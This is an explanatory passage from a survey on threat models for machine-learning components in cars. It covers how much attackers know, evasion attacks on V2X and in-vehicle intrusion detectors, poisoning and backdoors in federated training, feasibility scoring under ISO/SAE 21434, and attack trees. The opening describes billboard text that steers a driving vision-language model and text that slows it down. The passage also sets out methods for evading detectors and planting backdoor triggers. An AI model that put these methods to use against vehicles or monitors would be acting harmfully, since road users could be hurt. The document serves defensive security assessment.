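A car has to obey some signs, so ignoring all text would not be a safe defence. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model with instructions to drive ahead chose to turn right when a billboard read "TURN RIGHT". The unprotected model also chose to drive on when a sign read "Road Closed". These are single examples and do not show how often such mistakes occur, but the two mistakes are opposite, so a defence that corrected only one could make the other worse.

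An attacker can use text that contains no order. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for longer than necessary. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during each extra second, so an attacker model for such a system should include delay as a possible goal.

### Common assumptions that few studies test

In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 90% of the studies measured an attack's effect on a single component, such as an object detector, and only 25% measured its effect on driving. Among studies of camera-based object detection, the most popular target, only 7% measured the effect on driving. None of the attacks targeted the software that predicts other road users' movements or plans the car's path. Later work has begun to fill these gaps, but cost is still an obstacle to tests on real vehicles. Shen and colleagues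 put the price of a suitable self-driving car at about $250,000.

Only three of the eight papers that proposed a defence tested it against an adaptive attacker. Other researchers found it hard to repeat the sensor attacks because only one of the twelve papers on them had released its code.

Two thirds of the attacks assumed white-box knowledge, 24% assumed partial knowledge, and 9% were black-box. Wang, Xie and colleagues treated the production cars as black boxes, and most of their stickers failed. A white-box attacker might have done better, but would first have needed a copy of the car's model.

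## Setting what the attacker knows about the model

The speedster, who sends false hazard warnings to clear a lane, knows that other cars run a learned detector but has never seen its output. An attacker with a copy of the detector could test thousands of false warnings offline and broadcast only one that passed. Researchers usually call these levels of knowledge black-box and white-box, with grey-box in between.

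The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three levels of attacker knowledge in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to query the model. Grey-box covers everything in between, from an attacker who lacks only the training data to one who knows only which quantities the model takes as input.

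### Six items to specify

An attacker model for a learned component should state, for each of these items, whether the attacker has it exactly, roughly or not at all:

- Architecture. This is the type of model and its layout, such as a neural network with four hidden layers.
- Parameters. These are the numbers that the model learned in training. An attacker who has them and the architecture can run an exact copy. For a neural network, the attacker can also compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each input would change the output.
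- Training data. The attacker may have the same data, similar data from a public source, or only summary figures such as averages.
- Input features. Most detectors don't use a message as it arrives. They first calculate other quantities from it, such as the change in position since the last message.
- Thresholds. A detector usually produces a score and raises an alarm above a fixed value. An attacker who knows this value knows how far a message can depart from the truth.
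- Access to outputs. The attacker may see the scores, only the alarms, or nothing, and may have five attempts or a million.

NIST lists the ability to query a model as a capability rather than as knowledge. An attacker model can list it under either heading if it also gives the number of queries. An attacker on the road may have close to none. *VEHIGAN* (Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) describes how a V2X detector reports a suspect to a central authority, which can revoke the suspect's certificates. The sender gets no reply, so the attacker may learn of a detection only when other cars start to ignore the messages.

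### How an attacker gets this knowledge

An attacker who buys the same type of car as the target can privately observe some of the model's outputs. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested altered traffic signs on production cars in this way, but the dashboard showed them only whether the car had recognised a sign. To get the model's parameters, an attacker would have to extract the software from the car's computer.

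Attackers can learn more about a model when the manufacturer uses open-source software. Anyone can download the driving systems Apollo and Autoware, so a manufacturer that builds on one of them reveals much of the architecture and the input features. The parameters stay secret if the manufacturer retrains the models on its own data.

Public data can reveal the input features of a detector inside the car. In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) used existing recordings from a Kia Soul and a generic decoding file for Kia cars. The file lists which bits of each internal message hold which signal and how to convert each signal's raw value. Engine temperature, for example, is the raw value times 0.75, minus 48, so a raw value of 180 means 87 degrees.

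A public dataset may even reveal how a detector decides. In *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), Lazeski, Zohner and colleagues trained decision trees, whose rules a person can read, on datasets widely used in research on in-vehicle detectors. Many of the datasets contained only simple attacks that were easy to tell from normal traffic, and the trees learned quirks of the data instead of meaningful signs of an attack. An attacker who downloaded the same data could find such a rule and avoid triggering it without seeing the deployed detector. The results are preliminary and cover only detectors that judge each message separately.

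An attacker who cannot copy the target can train a substitute model for the same task, find inputs that fool the substitute, and use them on the target. This works if the two models have similar weaknesses, which is more likely if they share training data and input features. The attack often fails when they don't share these, which may be one reason most of the altered signs did not fool the production cars.

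### The argument for a fully informed attacker

A manufacturer may install the same model in a million cars and leave it there for years. If one person extracts the parameters and publishes them, every later attacker is a white-box attacker, and a test that assumed the parameters were secret no longer applies.

There is also a logical argument. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), which covers computer networks in general, therefore treats white-box tests as an upper bound on vulnerability and concludes that a model which withstands them will also withstand black-box attacks. This is true of the best possible white-box attack, but an experiment measures only the attack that the researchers found:

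> best black-box success ≤ best white-box success
>
> measured white-box success ≤ best white-box success

Neither line rules out a black-box attack that does better than the measured white-box one, because a test that gives the attacker every parameter can still be weak if the search uses them poorly.

The attacker should also be adaptive, with a search designed for the particular defence. The NIST taxonomy counts knowledge of the defences as part of white-box knowledge. Dang and colleagues, for example, made their detector more robust by retraining it on manipulated examples from one simple attack. Its accuracy was then between 98.95% and 99.47% against four white-box attacks. This is good evidence about those four attacks, but an adaptive attacker would study the retrained detector and look for a different attack that works against it.

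Critics reply that such tests can overstate the practical risk, both because few attackers will have full knowledge and because many white-box tests also let the attacker make impossible changes. *Categorical Robustness Assessment*, for instance, alters statistics that a detector calculates from network traffic, and acknowledges that real traffic might not be able to produce every altered value. *On the Feasibility of Evasion Attacks against CAN based Automotive Intrusion Detection* found that the constraints of in-vehicle networks severely limit what an attacker can do, and that success depends substantially on both the detector and the attacker's knowledge.

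The objection about impossible changes concerns the attacker's capabilities. An experimenter can answer it by keeping the attacker fully informed but allowing only changes that a real sender could make. The objection that attackers rarely have full knowledge remains, but it concerns how likely an attack is, not whether the model has a weakness. The table shows which claims each assumption can support.

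| What the attacker has | What a successful attack shows | What a failed attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the defences | Someone with a copy of the system could exploit it | Good evidence of robustness, if the search was strong |
| Some of the six items | Those items are enough | This method needed more |
| Only the outputs, for a set number of tries | Anyone with that access could do it | That number of tries was too few for this method |
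| Only a substitute model | The attack works without access to the target | Very little, since a better substitute might work |

### V2X detectors with "black-box" attackers

Shahriar and colleagues tested several levels of attacker knowledge on one type of detector, which is built by training two neural networks against each other. One network generates sequences of driving data, and the other learns to distinguish them from genuine ones. After training, the second network serves as the detector. It checks a car's last ten messages and raises an alarm if they look less genuine than 99% of honest traffic.

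The researchers trained 60 such detectors and attacked the best ten. They focused on attacks that make an honest car look suspicious. An attacker with white-box knowledge who changed each input by 1% of its range raised the false alarm rate from under 1% to about 50% on average. Random changes of the same size had no effect. At 2%, the attack made nearly every honest sequence cause an alarm, but random changes of that size also caused alarms in slightly less than 40% of cases on average.

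For the black-box test, they designed the changes on the best detector and tried them on the other nine. At 2%, the changes produced false alarms in 25% to 70% of cases, compared with 20% to 60% for random noise, so knowledge of a sibling model gave almost no advantage. The sibling had the same training data, input features and basic design as the target. By the six items, this is a well-informed grey-box attacker, so the failure is more impressive than it would be for a true black-box attacker.

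The proposed defence, VehiGAN, averages the outputs of several detectors picked at random from a larger pool. When an attacker knew only the best detector in the pool, the false alarm rate usually stayed below 5% if the pool had at least five detectors and VehiGAN used at least two. Shahriar and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker who knew every detector and designed the input changes against all of them together. The rate still mostly stayed below 5% with more than five detectors in the pool and at least five in use.

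However, every attack used the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and takes a single step. Methods that recompute the gradient after each of many small steps are usually stronger. The attacks that tried to make false messages look honest failed against all ten detectors, and the researchers dropped them from the remaining tests. Because those attacks used only the single-step method, their failure is weak evidence that a driver could not send false messages unnoticed.

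The attacker's capability is also hard to match to a real attacker. A sender chooses six relevant values in each message, but the attack changes twelve calculated features independently, so some of the resulting combinations could not come from any message. To make an honest car look suspicious, the attacker would have to alter that car's messages. The car's signature prevents this once the messages are sent, so the attacker would first need access to the car's sensors or software.

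*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* also calls its attacker black-box. This attacker doesn't have the detector's parameters but knows the mean and standard deviation of each input and how the system processes its data. The attacker fills gaps in the data with average values, then shifts the inputs that naturally vary most, since an unusual value is least noticeable there.

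| Item | "Black-box" attacker of VehiGAN | "Black-box" attacker of the reinforcement-learning detector |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A close relative of the target | Not needed |
| Parameters | No | No |
| Training data | The same data | Means and standard deviations |
| Input features | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Not specified | Not specified |
| Outputs | Not used | Not specified |

The researchers tested the attack on cars that report random speeds. It succeeded in 58% to 78% of attempts against the reinforcement-learning detector, but in only 0.3% to 35% against XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. In most tests, the reinforcement-learning detector had been better than XGBoost at handling gaps that no attacker exploited.

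With 1% of the data missing at random, the paper reports 72% success for the attacker but an F1 score of 0.83 for the detector. F1 combines the share of false messages that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that missed 72% of all false messages could not score above 0.44, so the success rate must refer to a smaller group, presumably the messages that the attacker altered.

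In another attack, the attacker removes data and fills the gaps with values 1.8 to 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. This attack reversed the ranking of the two detectors. The reinforcement-learning detector's F1 score fell gradually from 1.00 to 0.93, while XGBoost's dropped from 0.98 to 0.83 at the second of five attack strengths. The researchers chose the range empirically to do the most damage. A real attacker would need to see the outputs of the detector, or of a good substitute, to tune the range in the same way, so this "black-box" attacker benefits from knowledge that the description leaves out.

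### Detectors inside the car

In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) tested five detectors on traffic recorded from a real car's internal network. Each detector judges one message at a time from its eight data bytes. The attacker has white-box knowledge of one detector, a neural network, and can change every byte (0 to 255) by up to 1 or up to 5. The other four detectors use decision trees, which have no gradient to follow, so the researchers attacked them with the messages they had designed against the network. The network therefore serves as a substitute model for the tree detectors, with the same training data and input features.

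The table shows the share of malicious messages that each detector missed when the messages falsely reported that the reversing light was on.

| Detector | Unmodified attack | Single step, up to 5 | Random start and many steps, up to 1 | Random start and many steps, up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 11% | 11% | 21% | 46% |
| Decision tree | 2% | 2% | 59% | 95% |
| Random forest | 2% | 2% | 39% | 93% |
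| Extra trees | 2% | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| XGBoost | 2% | 2% | 53% | 93% |

Testing with only the single-step attack would have made all five detectors look robust. The many-step attack also did more damage to most of the tree detectors than to the network whose parameters the attacker knew, so testing only that white-box network would have missed the worst results.

It is less clear whether the attack succeeded because of the attacker's knowledge of the model. The single-step attack did not change the number of missed messages for any of the four tree detectors, and neither did a version that repeats the step without a random start. The attack that worked begins by changing the bytes at random, so random changes alone might explain much of its success. The study does not include the comparison with random noise that Shahriar and colleagues made. If noise works as well, the attacker needs no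 knowledge of the model, which would be worse for the defender.

The rate before the attack matters just as much. In the engine-temperature test, the neural network missed all 88 malicious messages before anyone manipulated them, so the attack could not lower detection any further. Hossain and Moriano still report a 100% success rate against the network and call it a complete failure to detect manipulated messages. The manipulated set also contained only six messages.

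Hossain and Moriano kept the message identifier and length fixed, so the altered messages are valid on the network. They do not claim that the messages still have their original effect. If changing a byte by 5 evades the detector but also stops the false light signal, the attacker has gained nothing. A follow-up study would need to replay the altered messages to the receiving control unit and check how the unit responds.

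### Extra parameters for jointly trained models

For a poisoner in federated learning, the experimenter has to specify, in addition to the six items, the share of participants the attacker controls, the training rounds in which they take part, and what the attacker sees of the other cars' updates. The description should also state whether the attacker can change only the training data or can write the update directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

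Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, varied the share of participants attacked. They simulated 94 vehicles that learn to recognise a flood of malicious messages without a central server. In each of 201 rounds, every vehicle trains on its own data, sends its model to its neighbours and averages the models it receives with its own. The attacker relabels some or all of the malicious training messages on the chosen vehicles as benign. They call this targeted poisoning because it causes one kind of error, whereas NIST uses the term for attacks on a small number of chosen inputs.

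| Vehicles with false labels | Attacks missed, half of the labels changed | Attacks missed, all of them changed |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle that trains alone | 54% | 100% |
| 25 of 94 | 46% | 55% |
| 47 of 94 | 55% | 67% |
| 70 of 94 | 68% | 85% |

A vehicle that trained alone without an attack missed 23%. In two of the joint-training cases, the published rates of missed and detected attacks add up to more than 100%, apparently because the paper swaps two columns. The table above is based on the detection rates, which give 67% and 68% instead of the printed 81% and 84%.

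Demir and colleagues chose the poisoned vehicles in three ways: those with the most neighbours, those in the largest connected groups, and those that were connected most often. Each method would require the attacker to know a good deal about the network. They report that choosing vehicles with the most neighbours does the most damage, but with the columns corrected, the three methods differ by only a few percentage points. The results do not show whether knowing the network helps at all, because there is no comparison with randomly chosen vehicles.

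Demir and colleagues also tested a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when a message contains a chosen trigger, here a particular position. When a vehicle trained alone, adding the trigger to 10% of its training data made it miss 94% of malicious messages with the trigger but hardly changed its performance on other messages. In joint training, poisoning 10 vehicles fooled the others only about 20% of the time, and reaching 90% took 70 vehicles. It is hard to imagine an attacker compromising three quarters of a fleet on public roads, so the results for small shares of poisoned vehicles are more useful.

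Demir and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds under attack, which could matter a great deal because honest training can undo earlier damage. If each honest round removed 10% of the remaining error from an attack, only 12% would be left after 20 rounds. An attacker active in the last few rounds before the manufacturer releases the model could then do more harm than one who stops halfway. In a large fleet, the attacker may also have to wait to be chosen. If a server picks 100 of 1,000 cars at random for each round, an attacker with one car takes part in about 20 of 201 rounds.

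The view of other cars' updates determines how precisely an attacker can steer the result. A server that averages the updates *u* from *n* cars computes:

> new model = old model + (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose an attacker controls one of ten cars and wants the average of their updates to equal *d*. The attacker has to send 10*d* minus the sum of the nine honest updates, and so must first see those updates or their sum. An attacker who can't see them might send 10*d* and hope that the honest updates largely cancel out. Either update could be far larger than normal, so a server that limits the size of updates would weaken the attack. In the network that Demir and colleagues simulated, each vehicle receives its neighbours' models as a normal part of training, so an attacker inside the network would already have a partial view. Their simulated attacker does not use this view and changes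 only training data, so the results do not cover an attacker who writes the updates directly.

A poisoner who knows the defence may also be able to evade it. To detect false labels, Demir and colleagues sort the training messages into two clusters and flag any message labelled benign that lies closer to the malicious cluster. This caught 78% of the false labels but also flagged 27% of the genuinely benign messages. An adaptive poisoner could relabel only malicious messages that already lie near the benign cluster. The defence against the backdoor removes training messages with unusual positions, so a poisoner who knew this could choose an ordinary position as the trigger.

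## Rating how feasible the attack is

A manufacturer cannot defend a car against every attacker that researchers can describe, so its engineers rate each attack by how much harm it would do and how easy it would be to carry out. The second rating, attack feasibility, depends on the access, capability and knowledge they assume the attacker has. A single disputed assumption can therefore determine whether the manufacturer builds a defence.

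### What the regulation and the standard require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. It applies in markets such as the EU, Japan and South Korea (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025, *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*). A manufacturer must show that it has a system for identifying, assessing and managing cyber risks during development, during production and afterward. An annex lists threats that the risk assessment must consider. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), these include debug ports left over from development and the extraction of cryptographic keys.

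The usual method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for automotive cybersecurity. Its procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), has seven steps:

1. List the assets to protect, such as the correct output of a sign classifier.
2. Describe how an attacker could compromise each asset.
3. Rate the impact on road users, from negligible to severe, for safety, finances, operation and privacy.
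4. Work out the attack paths, which are the sequences of actions that lead to each compromise.
5. Rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

If several paths lead to the same result, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest one. In its example matrix, an attack with severe impact has a risk value of 5 if its feasibility is high, 3 if it is low and 2 if it is very low.

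An annex gives three ways to rate feasibility. The simplest depends only on where the attacker is. Attacks over a network are rated high, attacks from nearby medium, attacks that need local access low, and attacks that need physical access very low. The second uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scheme for rating software flaws. Breier and Hou calculate that this formula also gives every attack with physical access a very low rating.

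Neither approach suits an attack that alters a road sign. The attacker touches the sign but not the car, so one analyst might classify the attack as physical and rate its feasibility very low, while another might classify it as nearby and rate its feasibility medium. The difficulty of designing a pattern that works would not affect either rating.

### Points for five kinds of effort

The third approach, attack potential, adds up points for the effort an attack requires. Breier and Hou reproduce the standard's example values:

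| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

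A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The knowledge factor measures how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. The parameters of a secret model would probably count as confidential, and those of an open-source model as public.

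The jump from 4 to 17 points for elapsed time is the largest in the table. It is smaller in the general IT security method from which the automotive scale derives, where up to six months scores 10, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). An attack that takes five months and scores a combined 8 on the other factors would total 25 on the automotive scale, which means very low feasibility. With 10 points for elapsed time, it would total 18, which the automotive scale rates as medium.

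Two earlier automotive methods, EVITA and HEAVENS, rate risk differently. EVITA, from a European research project, also uses attack potential. Abdo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity on Connected and Automated Transportation Systems*, explain that it combines severity and attack probability with controllability, which is how well the driver can still prevent harm. Controllability matters for learned perception because an attentive driver can brake for a stop sign that the system misses, but a driverless car has nobody to do so. HEAVENS starts from six kinds of threat, such as spoofing and denial of service, and derives a security level from a threat level and an impact level. Its 2021 revision added damage scenarios and attack paths to bring it closer to ISO/SAE 21434.

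Some analysts instead use DREAD, which averages five scores: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* gives attacks on cameras 4.8 out of 5, attacks on lidar 4.6, and attacks on satellite positioning 3.6 or 3.8. Because the average combines how harmful an attack is with how easy it is, a devastating attack that hardly anyone could carry out can get the same score as an easy one that does little harm.

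### A false hazard message and a printed pattern

The first attacker owns an enrolled car and wants to replace its message software to broadcast false hazard warnings. The hard part is getting past the check that rejects unauthorised software. One way is to disturb the chip with an electromagnetic pulse during the check, and the table uses Breier and Hou's reference scores for such an attack. The second attacker designs a printed pattern to make a particular model of car miss a stop sign. The scores for the pattern are illustrative and assume that an expert needs several months, an ordinary computer and a printer.

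| Factor | Hazard message, first attacker | Hazard message, repeated | Pattern, first attacker | Pattern, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) | 24 (low) | 1 (high) |

The owner has unlimited access to the car, and the message format is public. Anyone can reach a stop sign but can tamper with it only while nobody is watching, so the window of opportunity is rated "easy" rather than "unlimited".

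Two of the scores for the first pattern are open to dispute. If the expert finishes within a month, elapsed time drops from 17 to 4. The zero for knowledge assumes that a pattern designed on a public detector will fool the car, but most of the stickers that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on production cars did not. If the attacker needs the manufacturer's own model, knowledge scores 7 instead. These two choices are enough to produce all four ratings:

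| Time to design the pattern | A public detector is enough | The attacker needs the confidential model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a month | 11 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Up to six months | 24 (low) | 31 (very low) |

Analysts often state a rating without this detail. For example, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates the feasibility of using a sticker on a vehicle to make a neural network see an empty road as medium, because the attacker has to be physically close. On the points scale, even a difficult window of opportunity adds only 10 points, so closeness alone could not lower the rating from high to medium. A medium rating would also require points for the difficulty of designing a sticker that works.

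They rate the feasibility of poisoning the training data as high, citing "easy injection". In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) measured the effort of such an attack on a classifier of German road signs. The attack took 1,037 seconds on a home computer and reduced accuracy from 94% to 6%, so elapsed time would score 0. But the attack poisoned half of the training images, and they did not measure the work of getting tens of thousands of false images into a manufacturer's dataset, which is probably the hardest part. Schröder and Breier also concluded that time, computing resources and number of steps could not be combined into a single value for effort. The points method does combine such quantities, by assigning points to broad levels, and the result depends heavily on where the levels begin and end.

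### How much the attacker's knowledge is worth

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, compared two attackers who differ mainly in what they know. Both sit between a simulated car's lane-position sensor and its steering controller and falsify the reported position. One has confidential design data. The other has only recordings of normal traffic on the car's internal network and uses them to predict what the sensor would report next. Each attacker adds a small, slowly growing error to the predicted value, and the controller steers the car off course to compensate.

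The attacks were almost equally effective. Both moved the car about 1.25 metres from its intended line, where 0.9 metres was enough to leave the lane. Five learned intrusion detectors flagged at most 2.4% of the samples during the attacks, compared with 1% in normal driving. The scores, however, were far apart:

| Factor | With design data | With recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
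| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 (low) | 8 (high) |

ud din and Ahmed attribute the whole difference of 13 points to removing the need for design data. Only 7 points come directly from the knowledge factor. If an assessor changed that factor alone, the total would be 14, which is medium and one point short of high. The other 6 points depend on the judgement that the second attack also needs less time and skill. That is plausible, since the method is standard statistics, but a reviewer could disagree.

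The experiment also revealed something that the standard's score leaves out. Four cruder attacks, such as sending random values or replaying old ones, received the same maximum risk value of 5, although at least one monitor detected each of them in most or all samples. ud din and Ahmed propose a correction:

> risk = 1 + impact × feasibility × share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses

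This leaves the stealthy attack at 4.91 and reduces the replay attack to 1.83. But the formula treats an alarm as if it prevented harm. In the simulation, the replay attack moved the car 23 metres off its intended line while detectors flagged up to 79% of the samples. A manufacturer should apply the discount only if the car can respond safely to the alarm in time.

The stealthy attack may also be easier to detect than it seems. The simulation produced 1,000 samples a second, so a detector would raise about 10 alarms a second in normal driving and up to 24 during the attack. Software that counted alarms over several seconds might detect the increase.

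### Finding an attack and repeating it

The first person to design a working pattern may need months, but anyone who downloads the image can print it and stick it on a sign within minutes. In the illustrative scores, the total is 24 for the designer and 1 for the downloader. ISO/SAE 21434 does not specify which of the two to rate. The certification rules for smart cards handle this better, because they score discovering an attack separately from using it on another device.

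Breier and Hou found the same problem with attacks on car electronics. The electromagnetic attack on a software check can receive any of the four ratings:

- 27 points (very low) for the first attacker with unlimited access
- 11 (high) for an owner who follows a published procedure
- 15 (medium) for someone in a workshop who follows it
- 21 (low) for a stranger who would have to remove and reinstall the unit unnoticed

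They recommend rating an attacker who follows existing instructions, because cars can stay in service for well over a decade and instructions spread during that time. They also recommend giving a component no credit for resisting attacks until the manufacturer has evidence that it does. Neither the presence of a protective measure nor a description of its design counts as evidence.

One objection to rating a printed pattern only for the follower is that nearly all attacks would then get a high rating, since almost any attack is easy once someone has published the finished result. The score would no longer help a manufacturer decide what to fix first. The first attacker's score gives some indication of whether the pattern will ever exist. Reporting both scores, along with the number of cars on which the same pattern works, would be more informative.

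Unlike hardware, a sign classifier can be retrained and sent to cars already on the road, which favours the defender. An old pattern may then stop working, and the follower would need a new one. The low score for repeating the attack still applies to any car that hasn't received the update. Since patterns sometimes transfer between models, the manufacturer would have to test the old pattern on the new version before raising the score.

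### Attack trees and the easiest path

An attack tree helps an analyst find the easiest path. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below break it down into smaller steps. An OR means that any one of the steps is enough, while an AND means that the attacker needs all of them. The tree for a false hazard message might look like this:

> Nearby cars receive a false hazard message
>
> OR: replace the message software (get past the software check AND write a program that sends the warning)
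>
> OR: feed false braking data into the car's internal network, so that its own software sends the warning

An OR node takes the rating of its easiest branch. At an AND node, the attacker needs, for each factor, at least the highest level that any of the steps requires. If the internal network doesn't authenticate messages, the second branch might take a proficient owner a week with standard equipment, for a total of 4 points. The overall feasibility rating is then high even for the first attacker, although the branch through the software check scores 27.

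An easier branch makes a harder one irrelevant only if it can do all the same damage. Breier and Hou call this dominance. Here, false braking data would produce a warning about the attacker's own car, but probably not about an imaginary obstacle further up the road, so the manufacturer would still have to consider the harder branch for obstacle warnings.

The same test applies to the printed pattern. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign could cover it with a bag, which would also score 1 point but takes no expert to invent. The pattern adds to the risk only if it does something the bag cannot. For example, it might stay in place for weeks because human drivers and road crews still see a normal stop sign.

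Some trees also include defences. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* calculates a vulnerability score for each step from the number of defences and the type of intrusion detection. The formula doesn't measure how well the defences work, so adding a useless one can improve the score. Software can now draft trees. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a tool that scores every step on the five factors before rating the whole tree, because direct ratings of whole trees are often unreliable.

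An analyst can check a tree for missing branches against the Automotive Threat Matrix from Auto-ISAC, an industry group that shares information about cyber threats to vehicles. The matrix follows the model of MITRE ATT&CK, a general catalogue of attacker behaviour. Each column is a tactic, which is an attacker's aim at one stage, such as gaining a first foothold, and lists techniques for achieving it. The matrix does not assign feasibility points, so the analyst still has to score each branch.

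### Recent guidance on learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the main new document on AI in cars. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by design errors, random hardware faults, and wrong or inadequate outputs from AI components, but it does not provide a way to rate attackers. ISO's August 2024 draft leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards, and its table of related publications omits ISO/SAE 21434. A team that finds a weakness through ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has to add it to the security assessment on its own.

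Pavlitska and colleagues propose analysing safety and security side by side, starting from the same description of the system. Their comparison of standards links ISO/SAE 21434 to only one of five common weaknesses of neural networks. Wooderson and colleagues match types of attack to functions in the car. For example, they match altered signs to sign recognition, and poisoning and model theft to battery management. Their list can help a team identify threats, but it does not rate how feasible they are.

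A planned supplement to ISO/SAE 21434 would let a manufacturer tell a supplier how hard an attack must be once the defences are in place. Wooderson, in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), called this targeted attack feasibility and expected the supplement to be published in early 2026, but Breier and Hou still listed it as awaiting publication in October 2026. For a sign classifier, a target of "low or below" would mean little unless the contract also specified whether it applied to the first attacker or to a follower. According to Eaton's *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition* (2025), development of a second edition of the main standard starts in 2026 and is expected to take at least three years.

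### What real attackers have done

The best-documented crimes required much less skill than most research assumes. Thieves have stolen cars using inexpensive devices that connect to the car's internal network through parts accessible from outside and inject false messages. A thief who buys such a device is what Breier and Hou call a follower. The attack targets a network that accepts unauthenticated messages and involves no learned model.

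Researchers' attacks on real automotive components show a similar pattern. Breier and Hou examined ten attacks published between 2008 and 2025, on targets such as keyless entry systems, immobilisers and a car's central computer. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update function, and four attacked a cryptographic calculation; one did both. None tried to make a learned model give a wrong answer. These attacks provide little evidence of how often attackers target perception, because they were demonstrations rather than crimes and Breier and Hou selected them to study hardware attacks.

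In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by an even simpler method, placing traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. This would score about 1 point, since a layman can do it in a few seconds with only a cone. It is the only one of these cases that involved learned perception, and the cars were not fooled, because the cone was real.

This small group contains no documented case of an attacker fooling a learned model in ordinary traffic. The group is not a complete count of incidents up to 2026, and some attacks may go unrecognised. A car that misreads an altered sign may leave the same record as one that makes an ordinary mistake, and Pavlitska and colleagues list the difficulty of tracing a network's decisions as a weakness that attackers could exploit. According to figures from the security company Upstream, cited by Abdo and colleagues, threats to vehicles' communication channels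 rose by 89.3% in 2020 and 2021, and threats to their data and code by 87.7%, but neither category separates attacks on learned models from other attacks on software.

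## Testing detectors on recorded messages

Few attacks are known from real traffic, so researchers mostly train and test misbehaviour detectors on simulated ones. They usually do this open-loop, meaning that the simulation runs first and the detector reads the recorded messages afterwards. Researchers can then run many detectors on the same messages and compare their scores. But the scores apply only to the attackers simulated in the recording. Such a recording also cannot show how cars that react to a false message change the traffic around them, as Gaber and colleagues point out.

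### From simulated traffic to a score

The *VeReMi* dataset of van der Heijden and colleagues established the procedure that most later work follows:

1. Simulate the traffic. The open-source simulator SUMO moves cars through part of Luxembourg for 100 seconds, starting at 3, 5 or 7 in the morning. The three start times give about 37, 100 and 500 cars.
2. Simulate the radio. Each car sends one status message a second, and a network simulator works out which other cars receive it, allowing for distance, buildings and reflections from the ground.
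3. Assign the attackers. Each car becomes an attacker with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%.
4. Falsify the messages. An attacker's software replaces the true position before sending. All attackers in a run use the same attack.
5. Label the messages. A separate file records the true position and speed behind each message, and which attack, if any, the sender was using.
6. Run the detector on each receiver's log and compare its verdicts with the labels. A learned detector first trains on some of the logs, and the researchers score it on others.

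The dataset has 225 runs, with five repetitions of each combination of five attacks, three attacker shares and three traffic densities. The runs contain about 39 million received messages, 95% of them from rush hour, so a score pooled over the whole dataset is a poor measure of how a detector performs on quiet roads.

Accuracy can be a misleading score when few messages are false. If 10% of messages are false, a detector that never raises an alarm is 90% accurate. Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore use precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of false messages that the detector catches. They count every reception separately, so a false message that reaches 50 cars counts 50 times.

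### Five attackers and four simple checks

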